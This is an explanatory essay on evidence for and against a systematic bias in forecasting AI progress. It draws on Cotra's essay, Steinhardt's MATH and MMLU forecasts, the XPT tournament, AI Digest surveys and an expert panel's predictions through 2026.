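### Cotra's case for a systematic error

In "Language models surprised us", a 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who was then a grantmaker, argued that forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress. Besides the contest, her main evidence was a mid-2022 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The researchers expected it to take years for AI to write a high school history essay or to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

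Cotra acknowledged that researchers' benchmark forecasts had improved by 2023, but she still expected more surprises, mainly because forecasters seemed to underestimate how much companies would spend on training. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and domain experts both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion.

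Her essay urges researchers to register their forecasts and warns about underestimating the near future, but it does not derive an earlier date for transformative AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the contest more loosely, citing it as evidence that AI has "consistently surprised experts" for over a decade. It adds that forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023, but that year's MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, below his median, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH.

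### One large miss, or a lasting bias?

A less dramatic explanation for 2022 is that forecasters had little evidence about a benchmark as new as MATH, missed one large jump, and did better after learning from it.

In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023 after a one-hour exercise with his research group. The group calculated that the MATH record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month and guessed that it would continue at 60% of that pace, which gave a forecast of about 71%. They also listed possible improvements and allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. Steinhardt then moved slightly towards the Metaculus forecast and settled on medians of 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU. The results were 69.6% for MATH and 86.4% for MMLU, both well within his range. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

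Hypermind ran a new round of forecasts for the same date and kept it open about a month longer. Its forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. In July their median for MMLU was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly called too low because it was below his 74% estimate for Minerva and Chinchilla combined. They had a month to take this into account, but the result still fell far outside their distribution. Metaculus users had much the same information and came close, so the repeated error may reflect Hypermind's participants more than forecasters in general.

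Later MATH scores fit the one-large-miss explanation less well, because progress was faster than the crowd had predicted even after Minerva's exceptional jump in June 2022. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing this progress, since a two-point gain doubles the number of problems a system can solve if it starts at 2% but changes little if it starts at 50%. One alternative is the odds, or the number of problems solved for each one missed. The 2021 forecasts implied that the odds would roughly double every year. Instead they rose about 14-fold between the record of early 2021 and Minerva's result. They rose 2.3-fold in the following year, close to the forecast pace, and then about fourfold a year until January 2025.

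### The XPT results

The XPT's 169 participants forecast AI progress along with climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. In September 2025, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the probabilities that they had given to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
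| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The 9.3% is most naturally read as the chance the superforecasters gave to a MATH score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. The olympiad figure is the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level as early as it did.

A low figure means that AI did better than the forecasters expected. A calibrated group's figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50% over many questions. On these four questions, every figure is below 50%, and the averages are 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. If the questions were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. But the questions are far from independent, because a few years of fast progress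 in language models would raise all four results together, so the evidence of bias is weaker than these odds suggest.

The errors were much smaller than Hypermind's in 2021. Superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and it is the only result that would have fallen outside their 90% intervals. The experts' intervals would have contained all four results.

The superforecasters underestimated progress partly because they lacked information. In the first stage of the tournament, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about that time. Steinhardt suggested that they failed to anticipate Minerva and may have run out of time, and that the experts may have looked better only because they had heard about it.

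Expertise also didn't help much overall. Across the 38 XPT questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did not beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. Many of those questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such an algorithm, but trend lines have also worked on faster-moving questions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight trend line to estimate that AI systems would match superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in late 2026. They had probably done so by July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

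### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest began asking its readers to predict AI progress in 2025. The research group Epoch AI scored the answers of 421 respondents:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
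| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts seem good overall, with errors in both directions. However, the respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their results show that people who expect very fast progress can predict benchmark scores well, but other forecasters could still tend to underestimate progress.

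Even they expected only about half the actual revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. On Cybench, some respondents reasoned that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

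A broader group has been less accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public who answer the same questions. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the record on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That score was only five problems out of fifteen, so the error may be less significant than the five-year gap suggests.

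The panel's forecasts of time horizons also soon became outdated. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In spring 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters expected an 8-hour horizon by 2028 and the experts by 2030, so the superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this question.

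Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the panel's forecasts, his own and others'. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that the FrontierMath record would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the record had reached 94% by September. He says his forecast was too low partly because he doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last.

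Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 were also somewhat too cautious. In January she chose ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by December and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In her August review (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts. Several systems got a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions. But progress in video and logistics was roughly as she had predicted, and AI was still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

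Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look more cautious than they are. If AI passes a December forecast in August, the forecast is already shown to be too low, while a forecast that is too high can still come true until the year ends. Cotra's probabilities implied about five successes out of ten by December, and by a generous count AI had managed four by mid-August. At a steady pace, she would have expected about three by then. This result agrees with her estimate of 30–50%, but the difference is only one task.

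### Where forecasters expected too much

The XPT participants overestimated progress on climate technology, which is evidence against a general bias toward underestimating technological progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts seem to have expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

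Forecasts about AI have also been too high at times. The contest's forecasters overestimated robustness to altered images. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved Metaculus questions found weak, inconclusive signs that users expected AI progress to come sooner than it did. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 questions and found no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto points out that some of the overestimated measures had little to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

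The results from surveys of AI researchers are similarly mixed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared predictions from 2016 and 2022 with what had happened by 2023. Of the milestones he could score from 2016, six had come earlier than the median prediction and six later. From the 2022 survey he counted nine early and none late, but none could be late yet because the survey's earliest median date was 2024. Still, ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

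Alexander suspects that people often name a number of years that sounds reasonable, no matter when someone asks them. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. This habit does little harm while a milestone really is several years away, but it causes large errors once the milestone is close. In 2022 the researchers predicted that AI would master professional poker in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019.

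Other forecasters have overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, assessed a scenario of very rapid progress that they had helped write. They estimated that the quantities they had predicted moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, and later revised this estimate to about 75%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule, and SWE-bench Verified scores were well behind it.

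There is good evidence that superforecasters and typical researchers have underestimated scores on hard benchmarks since 2021. There is much less evidence that all forecasters share this bias or that it extends to every aspect of AI.

### From benchmark scores to long-range dates

In the XPT, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not share a distinctive view of those risks. This is a limited test of whether short-run accuracy is a guide to the long run, because the long-run estimates were of catastrophic risks, not arrival dates, and most of the short-run questions were not about AI. But the result was similar in the AI Digest survey, where respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected them later.

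One reason is that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what the results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree mainly about how strongly benchmark gains indicate progress towards it. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and come with quick feedback, unlike a research project with millions of lines of code.

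Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have shown no single pattern. AI companies' revenue beat most forecasts, but Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by 2026. The AI Digest respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI capabilities have done much worse at forecasting politics and culture, which will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

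Long-range forecasts also depend too much on the wording of the question for a simple correction to work. In the 2016 survey, researchers' median date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. That 77-year difference is far larger than any adjustment one could reasonably draw from MATH and MMLU.

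But some long-range forecasts have already failed in the direction the argument predicts. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, partly because he doubted that success on hard problems with known answers would carry over to new discoveries. The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe had been bolder, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve it by 2040. In mathematics, benchmark progress was a better guide to real achievements than many people expected, but few other fields have problems that are so easy to state and answers that are so easy to check.

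Sempere suggests why good short-run forecasters might be too cautious about the long run. Assuming slow change usually works on questions that resolve within a year, and forecasters may carry the habit over to questions about decades, where it could fail badly. They would get little warning, because long-range questions take so long to resolve.

Correcting forecasts for the pace of progress seen so far would move some dates earlier and others later. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected most panellists to agree by 2050 that AI could outperform strong professionals in nearly all non-physical work, assuming that this happens before 2100. If progress over the 24 years to 2050 were 30–50% faster than the experts assume, as Cotra found for her own forecasts, the date would move to between 2042 and 2045. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario had AI going from fully automated coding to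 superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Both calculations assume that forecasting errors over months on measurable tasks will persist for years on much broader ones. Cotra did not assume this in her 2026 review. She had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. When AI completed those tasks earlier than she had forecast, she saw no need to automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme developments.
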